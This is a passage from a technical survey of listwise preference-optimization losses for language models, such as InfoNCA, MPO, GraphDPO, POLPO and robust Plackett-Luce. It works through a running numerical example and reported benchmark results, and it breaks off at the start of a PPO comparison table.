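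At any larger α, the loss is lowest at a finite gap between two answers' model scores, equal to the gap between the answers' preference scores divided by α. At α = 0.1, A should therefore end up 3 above B. In the two pools of three answers, the best answer's target at α = 0.1 is 0.99 in the first and 0.37 in the second.

Chen and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on UltraFeedback, which has four answers per prompt and ratings from GPT-4. InfoNCA scored 7.63 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a set of 80 test questions, compared with 7.34 for DPO on one pair per prompt and 7.38 for DPO on all six possible pairs. In human comparisons, InfoNCA beat the one-pair DPO model 57% of the time, but DPO on three pairs (the best answer against each of the others) did just as well, at 58%. The derivation assumes that the candidates come from the reference model, while those in UltraFeedback come from other models.

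These results seem to conflict with LiPO's, where the softmax loss trailed all-pairs DPO by 8 points on summaries and 16 on dialogue. Liu and colleagues call that loss NCE and cite InfoNCA as its equivalent, but they divide each preference score by the sum of the scores, with no exponential and no temperature. In their pools of eight, the scores add up to about 4, so even an answer that always wins has a target of only 0.23, compared with 0.125 under an even split. They attribute the poor result to softmax losses being suited to sparse labels, such as clicks, where most items score zero. A low temperature α would make InfoNCA's targets sparse too, so LiPO's comparison doesn't show how InfoNCA would have done.

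InfoNCA, like DPO, leaves the overall level of the scores free. Chen and colleagues offer a second loss, NCA, that also sets the level:

$$L = -\sum_{i=1}^{K} \left[ p_i \log \sigma(s_i) + \frac{1}{K} \log \sigma(-s_i) \right]$$

The first term pushes each score up and the second pushes it down. They balance at s_i = log(K p_i), which is positive for answers with an above-average target and negative for the rest. At α = 1, the scores in the running example would settle at 0.34, 0.04, −0.06 and −0.46. The difference between DPO and NCA was largest on reasoning. Mixtral 8×7B averaged 56.3 on mathematics, coding and reasoning tests before training on pairs of solutions, 50.1 after training with DPO, and 57.9 after training with NCA.

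### Accepted and rejected sets

All these methods rely on preference scores whose sizes mean something. Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Preference Optimization*, object that reward models are often badly calibrated, and use the scores mainly to sort each pool into two sets. Answers above the pool's average form the accepted set and the rest the rejected set. The loss, MPO, extends Bradley-Terry from two answers to two sets:

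$$L = -\log \frac{\sum_{y \in \text{accepted}} e^{s_y}}{\sum_{y \in \text{pool}} e^{s_y}}$$

The average in the running example is 0.525, so MPO accepts A and B and rejects C and D. The accepted set has a probability of 0.65. Within that set, the answer with the higher model score gets the larger push, so the loss pushes A up with a force of 0.15 and B with a force of 0.20. MPO therefore widens the gap between B and A here, the only pair the model ranks in the wrong order.

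A weighted version, W-MPO, adds a bonus to each model score in proportion to the answer's distance from the average preference score. With a bonus of 1 per unit of distance, A and B receive equal force, and with a larger bonus A receives more. The weighting changes which answers in a pool matter most, but it doesn't reduce the force on pools of near-equal answers. If the model scores start equal, the upward force on the best of three answers is 0.62 when the preference scores range from 0.99 to 0.01, and 0.67 when they range from 0.51 to 0.49.

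Gupta and colleagues compared the losses on UltraFeedback, starting from base models with supervised fine-tuning. The table gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2:

| Loss | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DPO | 16.6% | 16.9% |
| DPO, all pairs | 14.9% | 16.3% |
| InfoNCA | 14.8% | 15.9% |
| MPO | 18.4% | 18.4% |
| W-MPO | 20.3% | 20.1% |

InfoNCA does worse than DPO here, whereas Chen and colleagues found the opposite using the same dataset and a model from the same family. W-MPO scores about 3 to 4 points higher than DPO, but on Arena-Hard the two methods score about the same, at 12.8% and 12.7% for Mistral and 18.5% each for Llama.

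MPO's lead looks larger when an instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B generates its own candidate answers. MPO then reaches 49.0% on AlpacaEval 2 and W-MPO 52.1%, compared with 40.3% for DPO. But Gupta and colleagues copied the DPO figure from the SimPO paper and trained their own models on new answers scored by a newer reward model, so some of the 9 to 12 point difference may come from the better data.

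## Ties, incomplete orders and wrong rankings

Weighting by score gaps reduces the influence of close comparisons, but it still treats the higher-scoring answer as better. Often the available judgments don't establish which of two answers is better. If an automatic checker marks three of eight solutions correct and five wrong, this orders only 15 of the 28 possible pairs. A complete ranking of the eight solutions orders the other 13 pairs arbitrarily. With several criteria, there may be no overall order, as when one program passes the first two tests and another passes only the third.

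Pairwise losses can leave out a tied pair. The Plackett-Luce loss needs a complete ranking, so someone has to order tied answers, and the order they choose affects training. The order of nearly equal answers also affects training, as with B and C in the running example, which score 0.6 and 0.5. If a slightly different judge swapped them, the loss would rise from 2.52 to 2.90. The forces would change much more, from 0.12 upwards to 0.59 downwards on B, and from 0.06 downwards to 0.52 upwards on C.

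### Preference graphs

*Beyond Pairs*, from May 2026, replaces the ranking with a graph in which an arrow from one answer to another means that the first is better. Its method, GraphDPO, works as follows:

1. The current policy writes K answers to a prompt, and a checker scores them.
2. Answers with the same score go into the same class.
3. Each answer gets an arrow to every answer in a lower class. There are no arrows within a class.
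4. For each answer with at least one outgoing arrow, the loss takes the Plackett-Luce probability of choosing it over all the answers its arrows point to.

With DPO's log ratio as the score s, and N(i) for the answers below answer i, the loss is

$$\ell_i = -\log \frac{e^{s_i}}{e^{s_i} + \sum_{j \in N(i)} e^{s_j}}$$

averaged over the answers that have something below them. For two answers with different scores, this is DPO. For a ranking without ties, it is the Plackett-Luce loss divided by the number of stages.

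If B and C are tied in the running example, GraphDPO compares A with B, C and D together, then B with D, and C with D. The three losses are 1.29, 0.34 and 0.55, which average 0.73. Before averaging, the forces are 0.08 downwards on B and 0.22 upwards on C. Both come only from the comparisons with A and D, since the loss never compares B with C. The force on D is 0.87 downwards, because all three comparisons push it down. In general, the more answers rank above an answer, the harder GraphDPO pushes it down.

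The method can also add a known correct solution to the pool and give it extra weight early in training, when the model's own answers are rarely right.

*Beyond Pairs* tested GraphDPO on two Qwen3 models with 4 billion parameters, a reasoning model for mathematics and an instruction-tuned one for programming. Answers to GSM8K and MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, are either right or wrong. APPS is a set of programming problems scored by the share of hidden tests a program passes. Each preference method had eight answers per prompt. GRPO, also in the table, is a reinforcement learning method that compares each answer's score with its group's average. SWEPO is a set-based loss related to MPO.

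| Training | GSM8K | MATH-500 | APPS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 80.9% | 32.8% | 44.2% |
| Fine-tuning on reference solutions | 84.2% | 54.8% | 59.1% |
| GRPO | 85.6% | 84.0% | 68.7% |
| DPO, best against worst | 87.1% | 82.7% | 68.4% |
| Plackett-Luce | 88.8% | 82.3% | 68.8% |
| LiPO | 89.7% | 85.4% | 69.0% |
| SWEPO | 91.3% | 85.0% | 67.4% |
| GraphDPO | 92.4% | 87.4% | 72.9% |
| GraphDPO with a reference solution | 92.8% | 88.9% | 73.8% |

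The Plackett-Luce row, which *Beyond Pairs* labels PRO, is GraphDPO without the graph, so tied answers get an arbitrary order. GraphDPO beats it by 4 to 5 points on average across the three tests. The mathematics models had to answer within about 1,000 tokens on GSM8K and 2,000 on MATH, which is short for a reasoning model. Part of the large rise on MATH-500 therefore probably comes from the model learning to finish within the limit.

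Results with only two answers per prompt suggest that handling ties accounts for much of GraphDPO's gain over the Plackett-Luce loss. In that setting, the two methods differ only when both answers are right or both are wrong. GraphDPO then learns nothing from the pair, while the Plackett-Luce loss ranks one answer above the other at random. GraphDPO scored 88.8% on GSM8K, against 86.7% for Plackett-Luce. That 2.1-point lead is more than half of the 3.7-point lead with four or eight answers. Each of these figures comes from a single training run.

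Reference solutions helped most when there were few answers per prompt. They added 3 points on GSM8K with two answers and 0.3 with eight. Adding them to the Plackett-Luce version didn't help.

The evidence that deeper graphs help is weaker. Programs in APPS can have up to 11 different scores, but before training, the model's eight programs per prompt had three or more different scores on only 18% of 400 sampled prompts. GraphDPO improved on the untrained model by 17 points on prompts with two levels and by 36 points on prompts with four or more. *Beyond Pairs* attributes this pattern to the graph. However, the deepest group has just 13 prompts, and the untrained model already had partial success on them, so any training method might have produced larger gains there. Comparing GraphDPO with another trained model would be more informative.

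### Several tests that disagree

GraphDPO's APPS experiment still orders programs by the share of tests they pass. A program that passes the first two of three tests ranks above one that passes only the third, although neither passes every test the other passes. *Policy Optimization with Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) introduces POLPO, which instead ranks one answer above another only if it passes every test the other passes and at least one more. Economists call this Pareto dominance.

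Take three programs and three tests:

| Program | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | pass | pass | fail |
| 2 | fail | fail | pass |
| 3 | pass | fail | fail |

Program 1 beats program 3, and program 2 isn't comparable with either. A reward for passing every test would give all three programs zero, so it wouldn't distinguish program 1 from program 3. A reward for the share of tests passed would rank program 1 above program 3, but it would also rank program 1 above program 2.

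Of the six complete rankings of these programs, three agree with what the tests establish: 1, 2, 3; then 1, 3, 2; and 2, 1, 3. POLPO adds up their Plackett-Luce probabilities and trains the model to raise the total:

$$L = -\log \sum_{\sigma \text{ agrees}} P(\sigma)$$

Here σ is a complete ranking, and the scores are DPO's log ratios. In this case the sum simplifies to the Bradley-Terry probability that program 1 beats program 3. Program 2's score cancels out, as it should, because the tests don't determine where it ranks. If no answer beats any other, every ranking is consistent with the results, so the sum is 1 and the loss is zero.

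Listing all the rankings would be impractical for larger pools, since eight answers have 40,320. The method instead builds the total one place at a time. Let H(R) be the probability of ordering the remaining answers R without contradicting a known comparison. Then H is 1 when nothing remains, and otherwise

$$H(R) = \sum_{i \text{ eligible}} \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_{j \in R} e^{s_j}}\, H(R \setminus \{i\})$$

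An answer is eligible if no remaining answer beats it. The denominator also includes ineligible answers, because the model could wrongly pick one of them, and training should make that less likely. The computation needs one value for each set of remaining answers, at most 256 for a pool of eight. In the coding experiments, this added less than 0.1% to training time.

Suppose that in the running example A beats B and C, which both beat D but aren't comparable with each other. Only A can come first, with a probability of 0.275. After A, the probability of B then C is 0.511 × 0.574 and the probability of C then B is 0.281 × 0.711, which add up to 0.493. Multiplying this by 0.275 gives 0.136, the sum of the probabilities of the rankings A, B, C, D and A, C, B, D. The loss is 2.00.

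GraphDPO uses the same comparisons but multiplies the probability that B beats D (0.71) by the probability that C beats D (0.57), which gives 0.41 instead of 0.49. The two events aren't independent, because a low place for D makes both more likely. As a result, GraphDPO pushes D down with a force of 0.87, compared with 0.73 for POLPO. The two losses are the same, up to a constant factor, only when each answer has at most one answer immediately above it. In the coding experiments, they differed in 80% to 90% of the pools that contained any comparison.

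The clearest example of what a pass-rate reward can miss is a toy problem in which a small model had to assemble a FizzBuzz program. The program replaces multiples of one number with "Fizz", multiples of another with "Buzz" and multiples of both with "FizzBuzz". Each input from 1 to 60 was a separate test. POLPO reached a 90% chance of writing a fully correct program in every run, after about 100,000 sampled programs. GRPO with a reward for passing every test never reached that level within 512,000 samples, and GRPO with the pass rate as its reward reached it in seven of 15 runs.

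When the two numbers were 3 and 11, only one input, 33, was a multiple of both. After about 150,000 programs, the model trained on pass rates passed 98% of the tests on average but had a 0.03% chance of passing the test for 33. With POLPO, the chance was 99%.

Yamashita and colleagues then trained language models on MBPP, a set of short Python problems with three tests each, and on the easiest tier of APPS. The table shows the share of problems on which a model's program passed every test. The MBPP figures are averages of three runs, and the APPS figures come from one:

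| Training | MBPP, Qwen3 0.6B | MBPP, Qwen3 4B | APPS, Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 30.0% | 62.4% | 20.5% |
| GRPO, reward for passing every test | 41.5% | 66.5% | 23.6% |
| GRPO, reward for share of tests passed | 42.5% | 66.6% | 23.3% |
| DPO on every Pareto pair | 39.7% | 66.3% | 21.7% |
| GraphDPO on the Pareto graph | 41.3% | 65.9% | 21.8% |
| POLPO, ranked by share of tests passed | 42.0% | 67.4% | – |
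| POLPO | 44.7% | 67.9% | 25.9% |

POLPO comes first in every column, though its lead on the 4B model is within the variation between runs. It is less clear that the Pareto order explains the lead on MBPP. With only three tests per problem, programs with conflicting results were rare, so POLPO and its pass-rate version had the same comparisons in over 90% of pools. For the 4B model, the comparisons were the same in about 97% of pools, yet POLPO passed 75.5% of tests on average and the pass-rate version passed 71.9%. That is a surprisingly large difference to come from so few pools. Conflicts were more common on APPS, at 14% to 23% of pools, but the pass-rate version wasn't tested there.

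GraphDPO trails GRPO on all three of Yamashita and colleagues' coding tests, whereas in *Beyond Pairs* it led GRPO by 4 points on APPS. Yamashita and colleagues used smaller models for two of the three tests, built the graph from Pareto comparisons, and tuned the learning rate separately for each method. Any of these choices could have changed which method came out ahead.

The choice of comparisons mattered more than the choice of loss on instructions with up to five checkable requirements, such as a word limit or a required format. Models trained with POLPO met every requirement in 61.3% of cases and those trained with DPO on every Pareto pair in 61.0%, compared with 59.6% for GraphDPO and 57.1% for GRPO with the pass-rate reward.

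A model trained with POLPO learns nothing from a pool in which, for every pair of answers, each passes something the other fails. This was uncommon in the coding experiments, where at most about 1% of pools had different results but no answer that beat another.

### Guarding against a wrong ranking

Leaving out doubtful comparisons works when the developer knows which ones are doubtful. *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization*, from July 2026, deals with rankings that may be wrong in unknown places, because annotators are inconsistent or a reward model makes mistakes. It assumes that the observed ranking σ* has a probability of at least 1 − ρ of being right, and gives the remaining probability to whichever ranking would make the loss largest:

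$$L_{robust} = (1 - \rho)\, L(\sigma^*) + \rho \max_{\sigma} L(\sigma)$$

L is the Plackett-Luce loss. The ranking with the highest loss always lists the answers from lowest to highest model score, so finding the maximum doesn't require checking all K! rankings.

The proof works by swapping neighbouring answers. At each place in a ranking, the exponentiated scores of the answers not yet placed are added up. The loss is the sum of the logs of these totals, minus the sum of all the scores, which is the same for every ranking. Suppose an answer with a higher score stands directly before one with a lower score. Swapping them changes only the total after the first of the two has been placed. That total now includes the higher score instead of the lower one, so the loss goes up. Such swaps can be repeated until the scores are in ascending order, and each one raises the loss. Sorting the scores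 of eight answers therefore finds the ranking with the highest loss without a search through all 40,320 rankings.

In the running example, the worst ranking is D, C, A, B, with a loss of 4.17. With ρ = 0.05, the robust loss is 0.95 × 2.52 + 0.05 × 4.17, or 2.60. The extra term grows as the model's scores spread out, so it discourages confidence. With two answers and ρ = 0.05, training stops once the better answer's score leads by 2.9, whereas DPO would keep widening the gap. But the method does not detect wrong labels. If the observed ranking is the exact reverse of the model's own, it is already the worst ranking, so the robust loss pushes the model towards it as strongly as the ordinary loss would.

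To test the method, the team corrupted the training rankings of UltraFeedback and measured how well the trained models ranked answers on clean data. The measure is Kendall's τ, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. These are the results for Qwen3 8B:

| Training rankings | DPO | Plackett-Luce | Robust, ρ = 0.05 | Robust, ρ = 0.10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
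| Clean | 0.316 | 0.362 | 0.347 | 0.340 |
| Closest neighbours swapped in all | 0.281 | 0.322 | 0.327 | 0.319 |
| A worse answer moved to the top in 40% | 0.302 | 0.321 | 0.329 | 0.293 |
| A worse answer moved to the top in all | 0.039 | 0.103 | 0.146 | 0.076 |

Swapping near-equal answers does limited damage, even when every ranking contains such a mistake. Putting the wrong answer at the top is far more harmful, because the first stage of the Plackett-Luce loss compares the top answer with all the others. In the running example, moving D to the top raises the loss to 3.46, while swapping B and C gives a loss of 2.90.

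The correction helped a little with ρ = 0.05, but in the worst case it recovered only about a sixth of the lost accuracy. With ρ = 0.10, the model did worse in every row than it did without the correction. The pattern was much the same for the smaller Qwen3 0.6B.

In a second experiment, the current model wrote the candidates during training and a fixed reward model ranked them. A pool of four gives more comparisons than a pool of two, but also more chances for the reward model to make a mistake. The table shows how often the reward model preferred the trained model's answer to that of its starting model, and how often GPT-4 preferred it to the better answer in the dataset:

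| Candidates | ρ | 0.6B, reward model | 0.6B, GPT-4 | 8B, reward model | 8B, GPT-4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0 | 61.7% | 7.8% | 67.2% | 25.0% |
| 2 | 0.02 | 62.9% | 10.2% | 66.0% | 25.0% |
| 2 | 0.05 | 56.2% | 7.1% | 69.5% | 27.7% |
| 4 | 0 | 61.7% | 5.9% | 65.6% | 23.8% |
| 4 | 0.02 | 64.1% | 10.5% | 65.2% | 24.2% |
| 4 | 0.05 | 61.7% | 9.4% | 71.9% | 28.9% |

Without the correction, training on four candidates was no better than training on two when measured with the reward model, and slightly worse when measured with GPT-4. With the best ρ for each model, four candidates gave the best results. But the correction also improved training on two, so four beat two by only 0.3 points for the small model and 1.2 for the large one when measured with GPT-4. The best ρ was 0.02 for one model and 0.05 for the other, and the 8B model gained almost nothing from 0.02, so a developer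 would have to tune ρ for each model.

### Noise added on purpose

Rankings can also reveal a person's tastes or beliefs, so a developer may want to add errors to them to protect privacy. *Rank-Aware Differentially Private Release of Listwise Preferences for LLM Alignment* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that keeps the ranking on the user's device and sends out only a noisy label for each answer, marking whether it is in the top half. A smaller value of the parameter ε gives more privacy but adds more noise. The standard approach flips every label with the same probability, while this method puts most of the errors near the middle of the ranking, where a mistake matters least. For the running example at ε = 1, the standard approach mislabels each answer 38% of the time, while the new one mislabels A and D 27% of the time and B and C 41% of the time.

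Chen and colleagues trained models on these labels with KTO, a loss that needs only a good or bad label for each answer. With pools of eight, a small Qwen2 model beat its starting model in 52.9% of comparisons at ε = 1, averaged over four measures, compared with 51.1% with the standard noise and 60.8% with no noise. For Mistral 7B, the corresponding figures were 85.3%, 84.7% and 87.1%. The guarantee covers the position of a single answer in one ranking, and it weakens with each further ranking from the same person.

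## Whether trained models rank answers as intended

All the losses described so far are meant to make a model give better answers higher probabilities. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, checked whether publicly available models did this. On common preference datasets, most preference-trained models ordered fewer than 60% of pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing.

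### The 2024 measurements

The team tested 16 models on six datasets, using 1,000 examples from each. A model got a pair right if it gave the preferred answer at least as high a probability as the other one. The test used the policy's own probabilities rather than DPO's log ratio because the model uses only its own probabilities when it writes. On two of the datasets, UltraFeedback and a collection from Stack Exchange, a model had to put all the answers to a prompt in the right order. Random guessing has only a 1 in 24 chance of ordering four answers correctly, so a low score on those two datasets is weaker evidence that a model ranks badly.

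Models that had not yet gone through preference training also ranked poorly, and fine-tuning them on the preferred answers hardly helped.

Even perfect training would not always reach 100%, because DPO and RLHF both hold the policy near the reference model. If a share α of people prefer answer y⁺ to answer y⁻, the best possible policy satisfies

$$\frac{\pi^*(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi^*(y^- \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{ref}(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y^- \mid x)} \left(\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

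With β = 0.1 and 75% of people preferring y⁺, the last factor is 3¹⁰, or about 59,000. The best policy then has the right order unless the reference model makes y⁻ more than 59,000 times as probable as y⁺. Counting the pairs that pass this test gives an idealised ranking accuracy. The table compares it with the actual figures on AlpacaFarm, a dataset in which several people judged each pair. The idealised figures are medians over a range of values of β:

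| Model | Per-token average, actual | Idealised | Whole answer, actual | Idealised |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zephyr 7B DPO | 54% | 98% | 42% | 99% |
| Tulu 2 7B DPO | 53% | 97% | 42% | 99% |
| Gemma 7B IT | 54% | 73% | 40% | 93% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 53% | 97% | 40% | 99% |

People tend to prefer longer answers, which have lower total probabilities, and this probably explains why the whole-answer figures are below 50%. The idealised figures may be too high, because the calculation treated a preference as almost certain whenever everyone who judged the pair agreed, and agreement among a few people is weak evidence for a preference that strong. A preference of 99.9%, for example, would let training at β = 0.1 overcome a reference model that made the worse answer 10³⁰ times as probable as the better one.

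### Why a low loss can leave the order wrong

Chen and colleagues blame DPO's dependence on the reference model. Let g be the amount by which the reference model favours the worse answer:

$$g = \log \pi_{ref}(y^- \mid x) - \log \pi_{ref}(y^+ \mid x)$$

The DPO loss depends on the margin m, the lead of the better answer in β times the log ratio:

$$m = \beta \left[ \log \frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi(y^- \mid x)} + g \right], \qquad L = \log\left(1 + e^{-m}\right)$$

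The policy ranks the answers correctly when the logarithm inside the bracket is positive, that is, when m > βg. The loss must therefore be below log(1 + e^(−βg)).

The gap g is measured in nats, the units of natural logarithm. A gap of 10 nats means the worse answer is about 22,000 times as probable as the better one. Training starts with a margin of zero and a loss of 0.693. At β = 0.1, the loss must fall to 0.313 to reverse a gap of 10 nats, and to 0.018 to reverse a gap of 40. At that point the weight on the pair's gradient has also fallen to 0.018, from 0.5 at the start, so the pair has little further effect on training. Length alone can produce gaps this large, since 80 extra tokens at 0.5 nats each add up to 40 nats.

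In the running example, the reference model's log probabilities for A, B, C and D are −40, −65, −50 and −30. With β = 0.1, the six pairs stand as follows:

| Pair, better answer first | g | Margin needed | Margin now | Loss needed | Loss now | Right order? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, B | −25 | −2.5 | −0.3 | 2.58 | 0.85 | Yes |
| A, C | −10 | −1.0 | 0.3 | 1.31 | 0.55 | Yes |
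| A, D | 10 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.31 | 0.44 | No |
| B, C | 15 | 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.20 | 0.44 | No |
| B, D | 35 | 3.5 | 0.9 | 0.03 | 0.34 | No |
| C, D | 20 | 2.0 | 0.3 | 0.13 | 0.55 | No |

The pair A and B has the highest loss and is in the right order. The pair B and D has the lowest loss, but the policy still favours D by 26 nats. Training has not changed the order of any pair.

Chen and colleagues trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B with DPO on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data. In a Pythia run, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the wrongly ordered training pairs by the time the loss on held-out data reached its minimum. Most of the fall in the loss came from widening the gap between preferred and rejected answers in pairs the model already ranked correctly. The hardest pairs to correct had much longer answers than the easy ones.

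IPO has a stricter limit because it trains the difference between the log ratios towards a fixed target. If the target is 5 nats and the reference model favours the worse answer by 10, a model that fits the loss perfectly still favours the worse answer by 5.

The newest models in the 2024 study date from early 2024, but more recent experiments have found similar problems. In the HyPO experiments of 2026, even a reference model that had already been trained on preferences favoured the worse answer in almost half of the pairs. In the October 2026 comparison of ranking losses, the Plackett-Luce form of DPO barely improved Qwen 7B's ranking. That comparison used average log probability per token, so answer length can't be the whole explanation.

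### Methods that correct more pairs

RRHF's score has no reference model in it, so its ranking loss cannot reach zero while any pair is in the wrong order. Yuan and colleagues tested whether their trained model could serve as a reward model. They scored the two replies in each test conversation from the Helpful and Harmless data by average log probability per token, and counted how often the preferred reply scored higher:

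| Model | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Alpaca, before training | 45.13% |
| Alpaca after PPO | 46.03% |
| Alpaca after RRHF | 61.75% |
| The reward model that ranked RRHF's candidates | 68.49% |

RRHF closed about 70% of the gap between Alpaca and the teacher model that ranked RRHF's training candidates. Because RRHF learned from those rankings rather than from the human labels used to train the teacher, it had little chance of doing better than the teacher. BRIO, whose loss also compares the model's own probabilities, had achieved a larger improvement on summaries, but its test was easier because each pair consisted of the best and worst summaries in a pool.

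Permutative Preference Alignment (PPA) trains on a smooth version of NDCG and scores answers with the same log ratio as DPO. Zhao and colleagues tracked the pairs that the reference model ranked in the wrong order. Their plots show that PPA had corrected more of these pairs than DPO or LiPO by the time all three losses levelled off. Which pairs PPA corrected still depended heavily on the size of the reference model's gap between the two answers.

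The PPA paper also offers a proof that NDCG methods correct more pairs than DPO, but the proof has a mistake. It assumes that an NDCG method moves more pairs in the right direction, by smaller and more even amounts, but small movements don't reverse large gaps. Suppose the reference model's gaps follow a normal distribution with mean zero and a standard deviation of 10 nats. A method that moves pairs by 1 nat on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5, moves 98% of them in the right direction but corrects only about 8% of the wrongly ranked pairs. A method that averages 2 nats, with a standard deviation of 2, moves 84% in the right direction and corrects about 17%. Both cases fit the proof's assumptions, so the proof doesn't explain PPA's advantage in the experiments.

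### When the preferred answer becomes less probable

Training can make the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one while lowering the probability of both. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the preferred answer's probability while the loss improves. The lost probability goes to other answers, and the displacement is harmless if those are as good as the preferred one.

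Training a model to prefer one answer can make that answer less likely, even with only one prompt and single-token answers. When Llama 3 8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to as low as 0.03, but much of the lost probability went to other ways of writing the same word, such as "yes". When OLMo 1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most.

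This happens because of how a model scores tokens. Each token has a vector, and its score depends on how well that vector matches the model's internal state at that point in the text. To favour "No" over "Never", training moves the state in the direction of the "No" vector minus the "Never" vector. Suppose, for simplicity, that the vectors have one dimension, with "Yes" at 1, "No" at −1 and "Never" at −1.5. Then "No" minus "Never" is +0.5, which points towards "Yes". If "No", "Never" and "Yes" start with probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, moving the state by 1 in that direction changes them to 0.27, 0.06 and 0.67. "No" has gone from three times as probable as "Never" to about five times, which lowers the loss, but the model now usually answers "Yes".

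For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derive a measure of the risk, the centred hidden embedding similarity or CHES score:

$$\text{CHES} = \Big\langle \sum_t h_t^+, \; \sum_t h_t^- \Big\rangle - \Big\| \sum_t h_t^+ \Big\|^2$$

Here h_t⁺ and h_t⁻ are the model's internal states just before it writes the t-th token of the preferred answer and the other answer, respectively. The score is high when the model represents the two answers similarly. The team tested the score by training models on separate groups of 512 pairs from UltraFeedback with different CHES scores. The preferred answers lost more probability in groups with higher scores and gained probability in groups with low scores. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other did not predict this effect.

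In the most serious case, Razin and colleagues had Llama 3 8B Instruct write two answers to each of a set of unsafe prompts, then trained it with DPO to prefer refusals. For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals, and a reward model chose between them. After training, the model's refusal rate on the training prompts had fallen from 74.4% to 33.4%. Gemma 2B's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. The rates on held-out prompts fell by similar amounts. The training rewarded only refusing, so a trade-off with helpfulness can't explain the result.

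Training only on the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores prevented the fall in the preferred answers' probability and raised the refusal rate. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well, but beyond that the refusal rate dropped again. Adding a fine-tuning loss on the preferred answer also prevented the fall, though it raised refusals less than filtering did. RRHF and PRO already include such a loss, and PRO's text collapsed when Song and colleagues removed both that loss and the temperatures. Other losses control the level of the probabilities directly, including NCA and Im and colleagues' penalty on a pair's combined probability.

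*DPO-Shift* (2025) found displacement on test data as well as training data, and also attributes it to similarity between answers. It notes that UltraFeedback's answers come from different models responding to the same prompt. Displacement is probably more likely with pools sampled from a single model, since they often contain near-copies and an all-pairs loss trains on every pair of them. However, Razin and colleagues suggest that displacement is often harmless in general instruction training, where DPO has improved many models.

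With a pool of answers, some falls in probability are also intended. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) shows that a DPO step raises an answer's probability when the answer wins a larger share of its comparisons than the model's scores imply. In the running example, B wins two of its three comparisons (67%), more than the 64% implied by the model's scores, so the all-pairs loss raises B's probability slightly. C wins 33%, less than the implied 45%, so the loss lowers C's probability even though C is preferred to D.

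### Does good writing need a correct ranking?

Chen and colleagues compared ranking accuracy with win rate in Pythia 2.8B, using GPT-4 to judge the model's answers to 500 training prompts. Early in DPO training, the two measures rose together. Later, as the model's weights moved further from their starting point, ranking accuracy kept rising while the win rate fell. The loss on test data was still falling then, so the model did not show the usual sign of overfitting. In a second experiment, they varied how heavily the loss counted the reference model, and the two measures moved together more closely when it counted heavily. They suspect that widening the margins too far damages writing abilities learned in pre-training. Both experiments used one small model and one dataset, so the measures may diverge at a different point with other models or data.

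RRHF's results also show that a model can improve its writing without learning to rank a fixed set of answers. PPO raised the average reward of Alpaca's own answers from −1.18 to −1.03, matching RRHF trained on diverse beam search candidates, but the model still ranked the dataset's replies worse than chance. Conversely, BRIO's model learned to rank when trained with the ranking loss alone, but could no longer write summaries.

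One reason for the mismatch is that ranking accuracy compares exact wordings, and a model almost never writes a given long answer word for word. In the running example, the policy's probability for A is e⁻³⁸, or about 3 × 10⁻¹⁷, and D is 55 times as probable. But if A's content can take 1,000 equally probable wordings and D is a stock reply with only one, the model is about 18 times as likely to give an answer with A's content as to give D, even though ranking accuracy would still count the pair as wrong.

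A model's ranking of answers matters more when software uses the model's probabilities to choose between them, as beam search does. BRIO ranked answers better than the original model, so it benefited from a wider beam search, which made the original model's output worse. The ranking also matters more when the pool contains answers the model is likely to write, because changing their probabilities then changes its output. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend stronger reference models and versions of DPO that collect new answers from the model as it trains.

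## Comparison with a separate reward model and PPO

Preference ranking became popular largely as a simpler substitute for PPO. Its disadvantages relative to PPO are hard to measure, because PPO uses a different loss and also trains on answers the model has just written. Early comparisons varied both the loss and the source of the answers, while some later ones vary only one.

### One PPO step

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, describe a typical set-up. One step goes as follows:

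1. The policy writes answers to a batch of prompts, 512 answers in their case.
2. The reward model scores each finished answer. The trainer then subtracts a KL charge, which is β times the log ratio between the policy and the reference model.
3. The value model predicts the final reward from the prompt and the part of the answer written so far. The actual reward minus this prediction is the advantage.
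4. The trainer raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers that of tokens with a negative one. Xu and colleagues split the 512 answers into four smaller batches for these updates.
5. The value model trains on the same answers to improve its predictions.

The policy changes during step 4, so the later updates use answers from a slightly outdated model. PPO limits the damage by clipping. Let ρ_t be a token's current probability divided by its probability at the time of sampling, and let A_t be its advantage. PPO maximises the average of

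$$\min\left(\rho_t A_t,\; \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A_t\right)$$

where the clip function replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest limit. With ε = 0.2, a good token that had a probability of 0.50 gains nothing from rising above 0.60. If its probability has fallen instead, the clip doesn't apply, so training can still correct the mistake.

PPO normally samples one answer per prompt, so it would see only one of the running example's four answers in a step. With β = 0.1 and a value model that predicts 0.5, it would treat each of them like this:

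| Answer | Preference score | KL charge | Reward after the charge | Advantage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
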